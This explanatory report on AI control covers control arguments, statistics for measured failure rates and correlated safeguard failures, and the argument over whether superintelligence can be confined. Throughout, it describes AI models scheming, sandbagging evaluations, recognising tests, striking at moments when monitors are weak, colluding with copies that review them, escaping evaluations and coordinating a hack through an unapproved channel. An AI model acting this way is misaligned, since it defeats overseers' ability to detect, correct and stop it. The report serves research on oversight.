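# The limits of AI control: how controlled AI systems can still fail, and what the remaining risk means for safety strategy

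## What AI control is and what it promises

AI control is the attempt to use powerful AI systems safely even if those systems are working against the people who run them. The term covers both the safety measures and the research on them. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, introduced the idea in a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024. By 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using such measures on AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) inside their own companies.

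Alignment, an older and larger project than control, means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers and society intend. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) define it similarly in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries. They add that current work emphasises behaviour. This emphasis is a limitation because a system can behave as intended for reasons its developers would dislike. A misaligned system has goals or dispositions that the people responsible for it would reject.

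Misalignment does not always involve deceit, but scheming does, because a scheming AI strategically pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. The Decoder, reporting on a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, says scheming is much harder to detect than simple errors because the AI hides what it is doing. In this report, an overseer is any person or AI system that watches, checks or can stop another AI system.

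AI alignment is like a bank's effort to hire honest clerks, and AI control is like its audits. The bank interviews candidates, calls their former employers and watches how they turn out once hired. It also counts the cash drawers every evening, requires two signatures on large transfers and sends in auditors unannounced, and it applies these checks to new clerks and thirty-year veterans alike. The checks don't make anyone honest, but they limit how much a dishonest clerk can steal, even if the bank never finds out who the thief is.

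Google DeepMind makes nearly the same comparison in a 35-page plan published in June 2026, which treats the company's own AI agents as potential rogue insiders (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*). In it, the company concedes that the alignment problem may never be fully solved. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's alignment work, described the plan as an answer to what happens if alignment, the first line of defence, fails: "how can we mitigate harm anyway?"

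Shah also warned that AI differs systematically from human staff. An agent can act faster and on a larger scale than a dishonest employee. A bank ties a clerk's access to the clerk's job, but one agent may do parts of many jobs, and it is sometimes unclear whom it is acting for. Bank controls also rely heavily on deterrence, because clerks fear dismissal and prison, but it is unclear what an AI system would have to lose.

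Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, distinguishes between working on an AI's motivations and working on the options open to it. Developers can work on options by blocking harmful ones or by making good behaviour more attractive to the AI. AI control in Redwood's sense is mostly about blocking harmful options.

### The central claim

Redwood argues that AI companies should make sure their safety measures "prevent unacceptably bad outcomes, even if the AIs are misaligned" and the AIs deliberately try to defeat those measures (quoted in Wentworth, 2025). It holds that "no fundamental research breakthroughs are required" to meet this standard for early transformative AI, meaning the first AI able to speed up research greatly, at roughly the level of human experts. Redwood thinks meeting the standard would substantially reduce the risk from deliberate subversion. Wentworth's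 *The Case Against AI Control Research* disputes how much of the total risk this addresses.

Much of control's appeal comes from the claim that it is feasible. Nobody can confidently say the same of alignment, and a company that must deploy a system next year has an interest in a standard it could meet with engineering and effort.

A good deal hangs on the word "unacceptably". Redwood Research's *AI Control*, a short summary of the research direction, has a stricter-sounding version, on which an AI counts as controlled if it is unable to cause damage even when egregiously misaligned. Read literally, almost no useful system would qualify, because an agent that can edit a company's code can do some damage to it. The longer formulation is the workable one, and it obliges the developer to list in advance the outcomes that the measures must rule out. Google DeepMind's list, in Kahn's account,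 has three headings:

- loss of control, such as a model setting up a hidden copy of itself that nobody monitors;
- sabotage of work, such as agents quietly degrading safety research;
- direct harm, such as smuggling out model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

If a controlled system brings about an outcome on such a list, that event is a breach.

### The form of a control argument

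A developer who maintains that a model is under control has to defend three premises:

1. **Bounded abilities.** There is a known limit to how well the model can do the things a breach would require, such as hacking, planning without leaving traces or misleading a reviewer.
2. **Sufficient measures.** The measures would stop a model with those abilities even if it turned all of them to causing a breach.
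3. **Real application.** The developer actually runs the measures, on every copy of the model and every use that the argument covers.

The conclusion is that the model will not cause a breach, or is acceptably unlikely to, whatever its goals are.

A model's abilities and access determine what it could do, and its intentions determine which of those things it does. If control measures stop every possible action that would lead to a breach, the model's choice no longer matters for safety, whether the model is honest or scheming. Nobody can list every possible action for a real system, so evaluators have to sample them, usually by having a person or another model try to beat the measures. These tests produce a failure rate but can't prove that the measures will always work.

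Each premise can fail while the other two hold. If the bank's auditor goes through every ledger but the clerk understands accounting better than the auditor does, the bank was wrong about the clerk's abilities. If the evening count is flawless but the vault has a second door, the measures were insufficient. If the manual prescribes a count that the Friday staff skip so they can go home, the bank has a good procedure that it does not apply. Strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent monitoring still has no control argument about an agent that runs outside it.

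A developer who trains a stronger model also has to gather new evidence for the premises, because the earlier evidence shows only that the measures suffice for a model of a certain ability.

### Why ask about abilities

Finding out whether a model is scheming, the obvious alternative to control, is difficult because a schemer behaves like a well-meaning model as long as it expects to be watched. Observing more good conduct therefore does little to tell them apart. Tests designed to catch bad conduct have a related weakness, since models may recognise them. In the OpenAI and Apollo Research study, according to The Decoder, the researchers found signs that models knew they were being tested, which cast doubt on the results. Redwood Research expects this to get worse as models improve at recognising tests and at strategic reasoning, and concludes that limiting the damage a model can do matters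 more as confirming its trustworthiness gets harder.

It is easier to test whether a model *can* defeat a safeguard than whether it *would*, because evaluators can instruct the model to try and see how often it succeeds. FAR.AI's *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a report on the field's annual conference by one of its two hosts, calls this the most valuable thing about the control approach. On this account, "control" means both a way of assessing risk and the class of techniques that might pass the assessment.

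*Announcing ControlConf 2026*, the organisers' invitation, applies the same reasoning to future systems. It suggests that people thinking about threats can consider what AIs will be able to do without arguing about "inductive biases", the tendencies of a training process to favour some solutions over others. One reader asked where capabilities would come from, if not from inductive biases. The objection is fair for forecasts, because predicting what a future model can do also means predicting what training will produce. It is much weaker against measurements of a model that already exists.

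An argument based on the limits of a model's abilities still depends on its intentions in one respect. A measured ability is an upper bound only if the model was trying, and a scheming model might have reason to do badly on purpose. The argument therefore also needs evidence that the evaluators elicited the model's best effort. This is a narrower problem than establishing what a model ultimately wants, and probably a more tractable one.

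### What proponents leave out of scope

In his reply to Wentworth, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of control's main advocates, called the critique a reasonable statement of control's main limitations. The goal he defended was to stop early transformative AIs that scheme from succeeding at extreme subversion, such as escape or massive sabotage of research. He argued that this problem deserves a substantial share of safety research, but did not argue that solving it would be enough. Control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be", according to a further reply from the control side of the same discussion.

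The other large restriction is how capable the AI is. Wentworth reports that control researchers mostly do not expect their methods to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all tasks, and that they commonly say so. But Shlegeris thought control techniques would probably still reduce risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, a phrase he admitted was vague. No one in the exchange claimed that control would be enough for wildly superintelligent systems. One defender instead described using the period of control to develop AIs that are trustworthy and good enough at safety research to take it over from humans, after which control would no longer be necessary.

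Whether control applies only to schemers is less settled. Wentworth defines it that way, but Shlegeris answered that control would also address some threats that do not involve scheming, as a special case. He counts getting the useful research that people hope for from early transformative AI as a control problem only if the AI schemes, and otherwise as a separate problem that calls for somewhat different techniques.

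### Oversight and containment

Regulators and engineers used the word "control" long before Redwood did, usually with no opponent in mind. Song and colleagues use it to mean monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary, often in a feedback loop. A thermostat fits that description. AI control differs in assuming that the system may be trying to evade the control measures.

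In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to distinguish control from oversight, which policy documents often conflate. They describe control as acting before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens at the policy and governance level or after the fact, and mostly involves detection, repair and incentives. They point out that any oversight meant to prevent harm needs a control mechanism, because detecting a problem prevents harm only if someone can stop the system.

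Manheim and Homewood define control somewhat differently from Redwood. They count everyday malfunctions and simple machinery as matters of control, and they classify attacking a system to test it as oversight, whereas researchers in AI control treat such tests as central to their work.

Manheim and Homewood are also sceptical of the "human in the loop", the person whose approval an automated process requires. In some systems that approval is a formality, and the design neither enables nor respects the person's judgement. In others the process runs too fast for anyone to intervene, or the reviewer cannot tell what a change to complex code will do. A company can therefore have a human approve every action and still have no control argument, because the approvals do not show that the human would catch an AI trying to deceive them.

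Containment, or "boxing", is an older proposal than control. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry on the research site Alignment Forum, lists measures such as physically isolating an AI, denying it any machinery and restricting what passes between it and people. Control can include isolation, but it is meant to keep the risk acceptable even when the isolation is incomplete. Companies want AI agents to write code, run experiments and use the internet, and each of these permissions weakens the isolation.

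The distinction became practical in 2026. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, describes how AI companies hurried to lock systems down after agents broke out of evaluations that summer and reached real systems. She argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with the agents' abilities, and that neither containment nor control works on what nobody can see. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same week, supports her view of the tools, reporting that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their efficacy and limits.

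### The field in 2026

Redwood Research, FAR.AI (a nonprofit for AI safety research) and the AI Security Institute organised the first ControlConf in London in early 2025 (*London ControlConf 2025*, 2025). According to FAR.AI, the field then consisted of scattered papers, a few blog posts, and dedicated teams at the institute and at Anthropic. The second conference, in Berkeley in April 2026, drew 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. *Announcing ControlConf 2026* described control techniques as close to becoming "load-bearing" for the safety of real deployments.

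Companies had also begun to work on control. By May 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring its internal coding agents' traffic and had found various kinds of misbehaviour but no scheming. Anthropic and Meta had begun to publish tests of whether their models could carry out a side task unnoticed. David Rein of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security with the company's cooperation. Kahn reports that a prototype monitor at Google DeepMind had reviewed about a million coding tasks, and that most of what it flagged came from agents misreading instructions or being overeager.

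Those findings show that the monitors catch something but are weak evidence for or against scheming, because monitors would be most likely to miss a competent schemer.

Serious incidents followed within months. On 26 August 2026, Redwood Research's chief scientist and two METR staff members published an investigation of a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agents had coordinated the hack through a message board that nobody had approved. Redwood's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists the report among the organisation's most important work.

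The keynote speakers in April largely agreed that most of the risk still lay ahead, and they described two dangers. Before superintelligence exists, an AI that codes better than any human could hack its own data centre or sabotage the alignment of its successor. Later, a superintelligence could turn out to seek power, and its developers would have to contain it. Alex Mallen of Redwood added "fitness seekers", AIs that care mainly about scoring well on the task in front of them. They can do catastrophic harm without any long-term plot, for instance by doing sloppy work on tasks that are hard to check.

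FAR.AI said three strategic questions from the conference need more attention, including how much of today's control work will remain useful. Most current misbehaviour does not come from scheming, so measures that work against it may not work against scheming. Some measures would also become obsolete if developers could no longer read a model's reasoning.

Another is how much safety depends on pressure from outside the companies. One hypothesis raised in the opening talk was that the field is held back by companies' unwillingness to give up capability for safety, rather than by a shortage of safety techniques. If that is right, real application is the weakest of the three premises in practice, and better research does little to strengthen it.

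It remains unclear how easily an outsider can check that a control measure works. Rein's three weeks at Anthropic are one model, which required substantial access to the company's staff and infrastructure. Jonathan Bostock, another speaker, wanted researchers to treat control schemes as formal mathematical objects because he thought they fail in ways too subtle to catch by intuition.

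## What a measured failure rate can and cannot guarantee

A test of control measures produces a failure rate, which is the share of attempted breaches that the measures failed to stop. The conclusions a developer can draw from this rate depend on whether it bounds an average or every case.

### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability r(x) in case x, where each case is a particular task with a particular opportunity to do harm. An average-case guarantee bounds the weighted average of these probabilities, Σ w(x) r(x) ≤ ε, where w(x) is the proportion of the time that case x comes up. A worst-case guarantee bounds the probability in every case, r(x) ≤ ε for all x, so it still holds if the mix of cases changes.

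The worst-case guarantee implies the average-case one, but the reverse is not true. If the average failure rate is at most ε, the failure probability in a case x that makes up a share w(x) of the work can be as high as ε/w(x). A safeguard with an average failure rate of one in 10,000 may therefore fail every time in a situation that makes up one ten-thousandth of the work.

In control tests, evaluators assume the worst about a model's intentions by having the attacker always try to cause a breach. But they can stage attacks only in situations they have thought of and built, and they report the share of those situations in which the attack succeeded. The measured failure rate is therefore a worst case over the intentions they managed to imitate, but an average over the situations they tested. A reader told that the developer "assumed the worst" about a model could easily think the rate is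 a guarantee for the worst situation, which the evaluators may never have tried.

A single successful attack disproves a worst-case claim but is little evidence of how often attacks succeed on average. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same distinction in testing safety-critical software, between showing that failure is possible, which takes one counterexample, and comparing a failure rate with a required limit, which takes an estimate of the rate and a bound on its uncertainty.

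### What a clean record shows

The best result a set of tests can give is no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can take the highest plausible failure rate to be the one that makes this chance 5%, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n.

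The rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting zero deaths or complications. The true rate may be much lower than this limit, or even zero, but a clean record alone cannot show that.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.0003. At that rate, a model that attacked on each of a million actions where a successful attack would cause a breach could succeed 300 times.

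Even a small failure rate can make at least one failure likely over many actions. If each action fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N actions is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small. With a failure rate of one in a million and a million actions, that chance is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate (95%) | Expected failures in a million actions at that rate | Chance of at least one |
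|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | almost 100% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

These figures overstate the risk if the first failed attack ends the deployment. At a failure rate of 0.0003, a model that attacks at random moments has a 9,997 in 10,000 chance of failing on its first try. If the developer notices the attempt, understands it and withdraws the model, the chance that the model ever succeeds is only about 0.0003. Even an imperfect safeguard can therefore be very valuable, which is a good argument for control. But this holds only if the developer reacts to the first attempt and the model cannot tell when an attack is more likely to succeed.

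### Testing for very rare failures

Aviation engineers faced the problem of measuring very low failure rates long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion). If a system just met this standard, testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

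Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem, because the bugs that remain cause failures less and less often. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging record of one experimental program and found that it would need 23 repairs to reach the target. Finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years.

They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process test inputs quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) is more optimistic, even about ordinary software. It calculates that 4.61 million tests without a failure are needed to support a failure rate of one in a million with 99% confidence. Its simple test set-up ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so one core could finish in about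 four hours.

AI agents fall somewhere between these examples. Their tests are slow, but a developer can run thousands of copies at once, whereas Butler and Finelli thought the cost of a fault-tolerant flight system would rarely allow more than ten. If each test took an hour, 10,000 copies could complete three million tests in under two weeks. It is harder to make the tests independent and similar to real use. If the three million tests are small variations on fifty scenarios, they are worth much closer to fifty independent tests than to three million.

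*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates what an observer should expect from a system that has not yet failed. If the observer starts with no relevant beliefs, the probability that a system which has run for time t₀ without failure will run for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has only an even chance of lasting as long again. If the formula is applied to actions instead of hours, a system that has completed 10,000 actions without a failure has about a 1% chance of completing the next million without one.

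An observer with good reasons to trust the design can expect more, but that confidence comes mostly from those reasons, and the tests add little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the system will probably last a million hours has to believe nearly as much beforehand.

A good track record with earlier systems gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, one formula for an observer without prior beliefs puts the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company that has controlled five models without a breach would have a six in seven chance of controlling the sixth, assuming it is like the other five.

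Testing can support more modest claims. The assessors of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), showing by standard methods that a system meets this target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands, which is feasible.

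### Layers that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards. A monitor may review an agent's actions, a person may review whatever the monitor flags, and access limits may block some actions. Multiplying the failure rates of these layers gives their combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently. In that case, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them.

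The joint miss rate equals the first layer's miss rate times the second layer's miss rate *among the attacks that the first missed*. This second factor can be far higher than the second layer's overall miss rate. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks, and half of those misses come from a shared cause, such as a kind of attack that neither layer's designers thought of. Both layers then miss the 5% of attacks that involve this cause. In the other 95%, each layer misses independently at a rate of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. The joint miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3%.

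Engineers call this common-cause failure. A third layer with the same weakness would lower the joint failure rate only to about 5.0%, compared with 0.1% if the layers failed independently. When a shared cause accounts for most joint failures, adding layers of the same kind helps little.

The classic test of whether failures are independent comes from software. Some engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the outputs by vote. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass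 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about 100 standard deviations above the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program, and several of these were subtle mistakes in geometry. For instance, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

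The students could make the same mistakes without talking to each other. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure on an input is evidence that the input is hard and that the next program is more likely to fail on it too.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small program, and they did not conclude that separate versions are useless. The experiment drew a good deal of criticism, and they accused some critics of misdescribing their work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

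AI systems show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, varying the agent software, the model and the programming language. The 48 programs that passed the entry test failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many agents made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle enclosing them.

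Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the maximum from 10,469 to 419. It removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not those that a majority shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain.

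These experiments concern coding errors, but it is reasonable to guess that the results carry over to oversight, since a company that monitors its model with a copy or close relative of that model is much like a team that takes all its votes from one source. An attacker who looks for weaknesses that two monitors share would make the problem worse.

Evaluators can avoid the mistake in multiplying failure rates by testing the layers together and counting the attacks that get past all of them, but they then need as many tests as they would for a single, very reliable safeguard. Butler and Finelli warn against inferring independence from a lack of observed joint failures. In their example, each version of a program fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A tester could run the versions for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude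 that they are independent. The calculated reliability would then be wrong by a factor of more than 300.

### Failures at a chosen moment

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a random generator chose the test cases. A worn engine part also breaks whether or not anyone is watching. A scheming model, however, could wait to misbehave until no one is watching.

Suppose a safeguard faces 10,000 opportunities for an attack, stops the attack in 9,999 of them and always fails in the remaining one. Its average failure rate is one in 10,000. A model that picks an opportunity at random will almost certainly fail, but one that recognises the weak point and behaves well until it comes up will certainly succeed. The evaluators chose the weights w(x) in the earlier definition, but this second model replaces them by putting all the weight on the case where r(x) is highest, so only a worst-case guarantee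 covers its attack.

This argument depends on the model's ability to judge when it is likely to succeed. If all opportunities look alike to it, it gains nothing by waiting, and the average is the right figure. Most real models would presumably recognise some weak points and misjudge others. Evaluators can try to measure this ability like any other, although a model may hide it in tests.

Evaluators can also treat a whole simulated month of deployment as one test, letting the attacker choose when to strike and recording whether a breach occurs at any point, instead of making the attacker act in every situation. The average over such trials accounts for the attacker's choice of moment, but measuring it takes far more resources. By the rule of three, 300 simulated months without a breach support an upper limit of 1% a month on the breach rate, which still allows an 11% chance of a breach over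 a year. The simulated months also have to contain the kinds of weak points that real months do.

### When the work or the model changes

A measured failure rate is an average weighted by how often each kind of input occurs, and those weights can change even when nobody is attacking. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability can only be defined for a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to use its reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. A control test on routine coding tasks therefore gives no basis for estimating the same agent's failure rate when it administers servers.

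A small change to a system can greatly increase its risk, as happened with the space shuttle. To comply with a workplace-safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the shuttle's external tank. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that foam then struck the orbiter much more often, which raised the risk of losing a crew by about 80%. The earlier flights could not have shown this increase because they flew with different foam.

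*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with the systems for which engineers developed safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Those earlier systems had stable designs and detailed specifications. AI systems change more often, and people discover a model's capabilities after training, sometimes after deployment. If a company builds on another firm's model, the supplier may update it without notice, so the configuration that the company tested may no longer exist.

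A change that closes one gap in a monitor can open another, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain confidence after a fix except a long run without failures.

A cautious assessor can quantify doubts about whether the tests represent current use by counting every case in which they don't as a failure. The chance of a breach is then at most the chance of a breach if the tests are representative, plus the chance that they aren't. More tests under the old conditions reduce only the first part of this sum, so a developer who is 98% sure that the tests are representative cannot claim a risk below 2% on this basis.

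### One catastrophe or many small failures

An average failure rate is a good guide to risk when the harm comes from many small failures. At a rate of 0.0003, a million actions produce about 300 failures, and if the failures are independent, the count will usually be within about 35 of that. The developer can plan for the damage, compare the count with the forecast after the first week, and tighten the measures if it is too high. A model that waits for a few good opportunities is also less of a concern, because each success does little harm. All this assumes that someone recognises the failures when they happen.

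After a catastrophic failure, such as a model copying its own weights to a server outside the company, the developer may not be able to adjust the safeguard and try again. The developer therefore has to limit the chance that it happens even once. Keeping that chance below 1% over a million opportunities requires a failure rate of one in 100 million. By the rule of three, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure to show this.

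Google DeepMind's list of unacceptable outcomes includes both harms that accumulate and harms that come from a single event. When agents quietly degrade safety research, most of the damage builds up over many failures, so halving the failure rate roughly halves the harm. Creating a hidden copy of a model that nobody monitors is a single event. Applying the same acceptable failure rate to both would be too strict for some bad research results and far too lax for an escape.

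### Bounded risk in other fields

Defenders of control can reply that no field of engineering meets a worst-case standard. Aircraft crash and reactors melt down, but societies license them because the risk is low enough. A widely quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

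The reply succeeds against anyone who demands zero risk from AI control. It is a weaker defence of any particular number, because these fields have been careful about which numbers they rely on. Littlewood and Strigini note that the aviation requirement excludes software faults. The authorities considered setting a numerical limit for software errors too, but concluded that no available method gave trustworthy results and issued guidelines on good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini think those guidelines fall far short of the assurance needed. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

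When engineers did calculate the risk of a whole system, they were often too optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues compared such calculations with later experience. Just before the shuttle's 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis of known hazards would have given. The first full study of American reactors predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, while the worldwide record is three in about 15,000. Two of those three accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, happened in ways the study had not included.

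Experience did make these systems safer, but that experience included serious accidents. NASA's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the shuttle's risk barely improved over its first 25 flights and fell substantially only after disasters such as Challenger and Columbia revealed its causes. An industry can learn this way if it survives its accidents, but it is unclear whether the AI industry would survive the worst outcomes its developers worry about.

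Engineers can also choose designs that are easier to check. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that reliability analysis is manageable only if few components interact, and only in simple ways. Developers cannot follow that rule when building a large neural network, but they may be able to follow it for the access limits and shutdown mechanisms around the network.

The best precedent for control is probably British nuclear regulation. Littlewood and Strigini report that its guidelines never let an operator assume a failure rate better than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so the plant needs separate safety mechanisms to achieve a lower overall rate. An AI developer could do the same by claiming only the rate that its tests support and limiting consequential actions to a number at which that rate is tolerable. After 10,000 clean tests that represent real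 use, 100 consequential actions carry at most about a 3% chance of a breach, at 95% confidence and provided the model cannot choose when to fail. A developer could defend this claim, but the limit would allow far less use than companies now make of their agents.

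## Why control weakens as models outgrow their overseers

A cap on consequential actions protects a developer only if the model cannot pick the moment when an attack would succeed. Every control argument includes at least one such claim about the model's abilities. These claims tend not to stay true for long, because the companies that make them are also building more capable models.

The capability gap is the difference in ability between an AI system and its overseers. It varies from task to task. A model may write code better than anyone who reviews it and still be bad at planning a month of work. AI assistants also make overseers more capable. Control depends on how the model's skill at getting past a particular measure compares with the overseers' skill at designing and running it.

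### Options nobody foresaw and options nobody would recognise

Carlsmith describes two ways an advanced AI's strategies could exceed human abilities. Humans might be unable to think of a strategy in advance, or to recognise it as a problem while the AI is carrying it out. A strategy can have either property without the other.

Suppose a bank clerk invents a fraud that no auditor has imagined, but it leaves the cash drawer short. Nobody could have written a rule against the fraud, yet the evening count exposes it. Forgery presents the opposite problem. Every auditor knows that a clerk might forge a signature, but can't spot a perfect forgery by looking at it. The bank can still protect itself by phoning the customer before it pays.

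| | Overseers would recognise it in progress | Overseers would not recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseers could think of it in advance** | They can block it beforehand or catch it | They can only block it beforehand |
| **Overseers could not think of it** | They can only catch it | They can do neither |

Options that nobody could foresee weaken the evidence that the measures are sufficient, because human evaluators cannot try attacks they cannot imagine.

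Attacks that nobody would recognise do more damage, because neither monitors nor human reviewers can catch them. A developer also cannot withdraw a model after its first failed attack if nobody recognises the attack.

Carlsmith thinks it is much harder for overseers to find and close every dangerous option beforehand than to recognise bad behaviour as it happens. If a model is moderately more capable than its overseers, a developer may therefore fail to foresee some attacks but still be able to catch them through monitoring.

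Even then, reviewers have to check the harmful actions in time to stop them. If they check one action in 100 at random and an escape takes five actions, there is a 95% chance (0.99⁵) that they check none of the five. If the escape takes 1,000 actions, they will almost certainly check at least one, but they will be too late if the model finishes in a minute and a review takes an hour. Carlsmith considers these problems less fundamental than the others, since a company can buy enough computing power for AI reviewers to check nearly everything quickly.

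More computing power does not make a reviewer trustworthy, though. Carlsmith counts a reviewer as trusted if the developer can assume that it isn't scheming, as it can with humans and quite weak AI systems. A copy of the model under review might be a much better reviewer, but it might also collude with the original. Control therefore depends on the capability gap between the model and the most capable overseers the developer can trust. That gap widens whenever the developer trains a stronger model without finding a way to trust it.

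### The case that superintelligence cannot be controlled

The philosopher Nick Bostrom summed up the traditional pessimism about confining a superintelligence in a line that Carlsmith quotes: "sooner or later, it will out." One way to spell out the argument uses four premises:

1. A superintelligence has strategies that humans can neither foresee nor recognise.
2. At least one of those strategies leads out of confinement.
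3. The AI wants something that escape would give it.
4. The AI has enough time to find the strategy and carry it out.

The claim about unforeseen strategies is nearly true by definition, since a superintelligence would far exceed humans at devising and spotting strategies.

An AI may still have no way to escape even if its overseers cannot foresee its strategies. A chess grandmaster with only a king cannot beat a beginner who has a queen and a rook. But both chess players know the short list of legal moves, and no such list exists for a computer network connected to people and other machines. A sealed computer with no outputs might have no way out, but it would be useless. For any system worth running, the developer would have to show that the AI has no way out, and the people checking this would be the same people who cannot foresee its strategies.

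Anyone making a control argument has to assume the worst about the AI's motives. Someone with good evidence that the AI is aligned can reject that assumption, but safety then depends on alignment rather than control.

The premise about time is more disputable. If an AI has a constant 1% chance of escaping each month, its chance of escaping within five years is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%, and this approaches certainty over time. If better defences halve the monthly risk every year, the total risk stays below 24% however long the confinement lasts. The claim that an AI will escape "sooner or later" therefore depends on the defenders not improving fast enough. That is likely if they are humans working alone, but less certain if they have capable AI help.

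*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) argues more broadly that meaningful human control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable. Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, sets five requirements for such control: humans must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Clark (2025), who works at Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter *Import AI 435* that the paper touches on some of the hardest parts of AI safety.

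Redwood's version of control is less demanding than Aguirre's. A developer might prevent every outcome on its list without meeting all five of his requirements, just as a zookeeper can keep a tiger in its enclosure without understanding it or changing its appetite. But the requirements are connected. People can enforce a boundary only if they can tell when the system is crossing it, and they will use an emergency shutdown only if they recognise the emergency. If the capability gap is wide enough, people's lack of understanding of the system undermines the other requirements.

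Aguirre first argues that control is inherently adversarial. Humans would be competing against something faster, more strategic and more capable, and he thinks they would lose no matter what constraints they imposed at the start. The example of the lone king shows that this isn't always true, but it may well be true of a system with wide access to the world.

He also argues that the problem would remain even with perfect alignment. An AI that sincerely wanted human approval might still make decisions too fast or too complicated for anyone to judge. This is a serious worry about who would govern whom, but it is not an argument that control measures would fail, because a perfectly aligned AI would not try to cause a breach.

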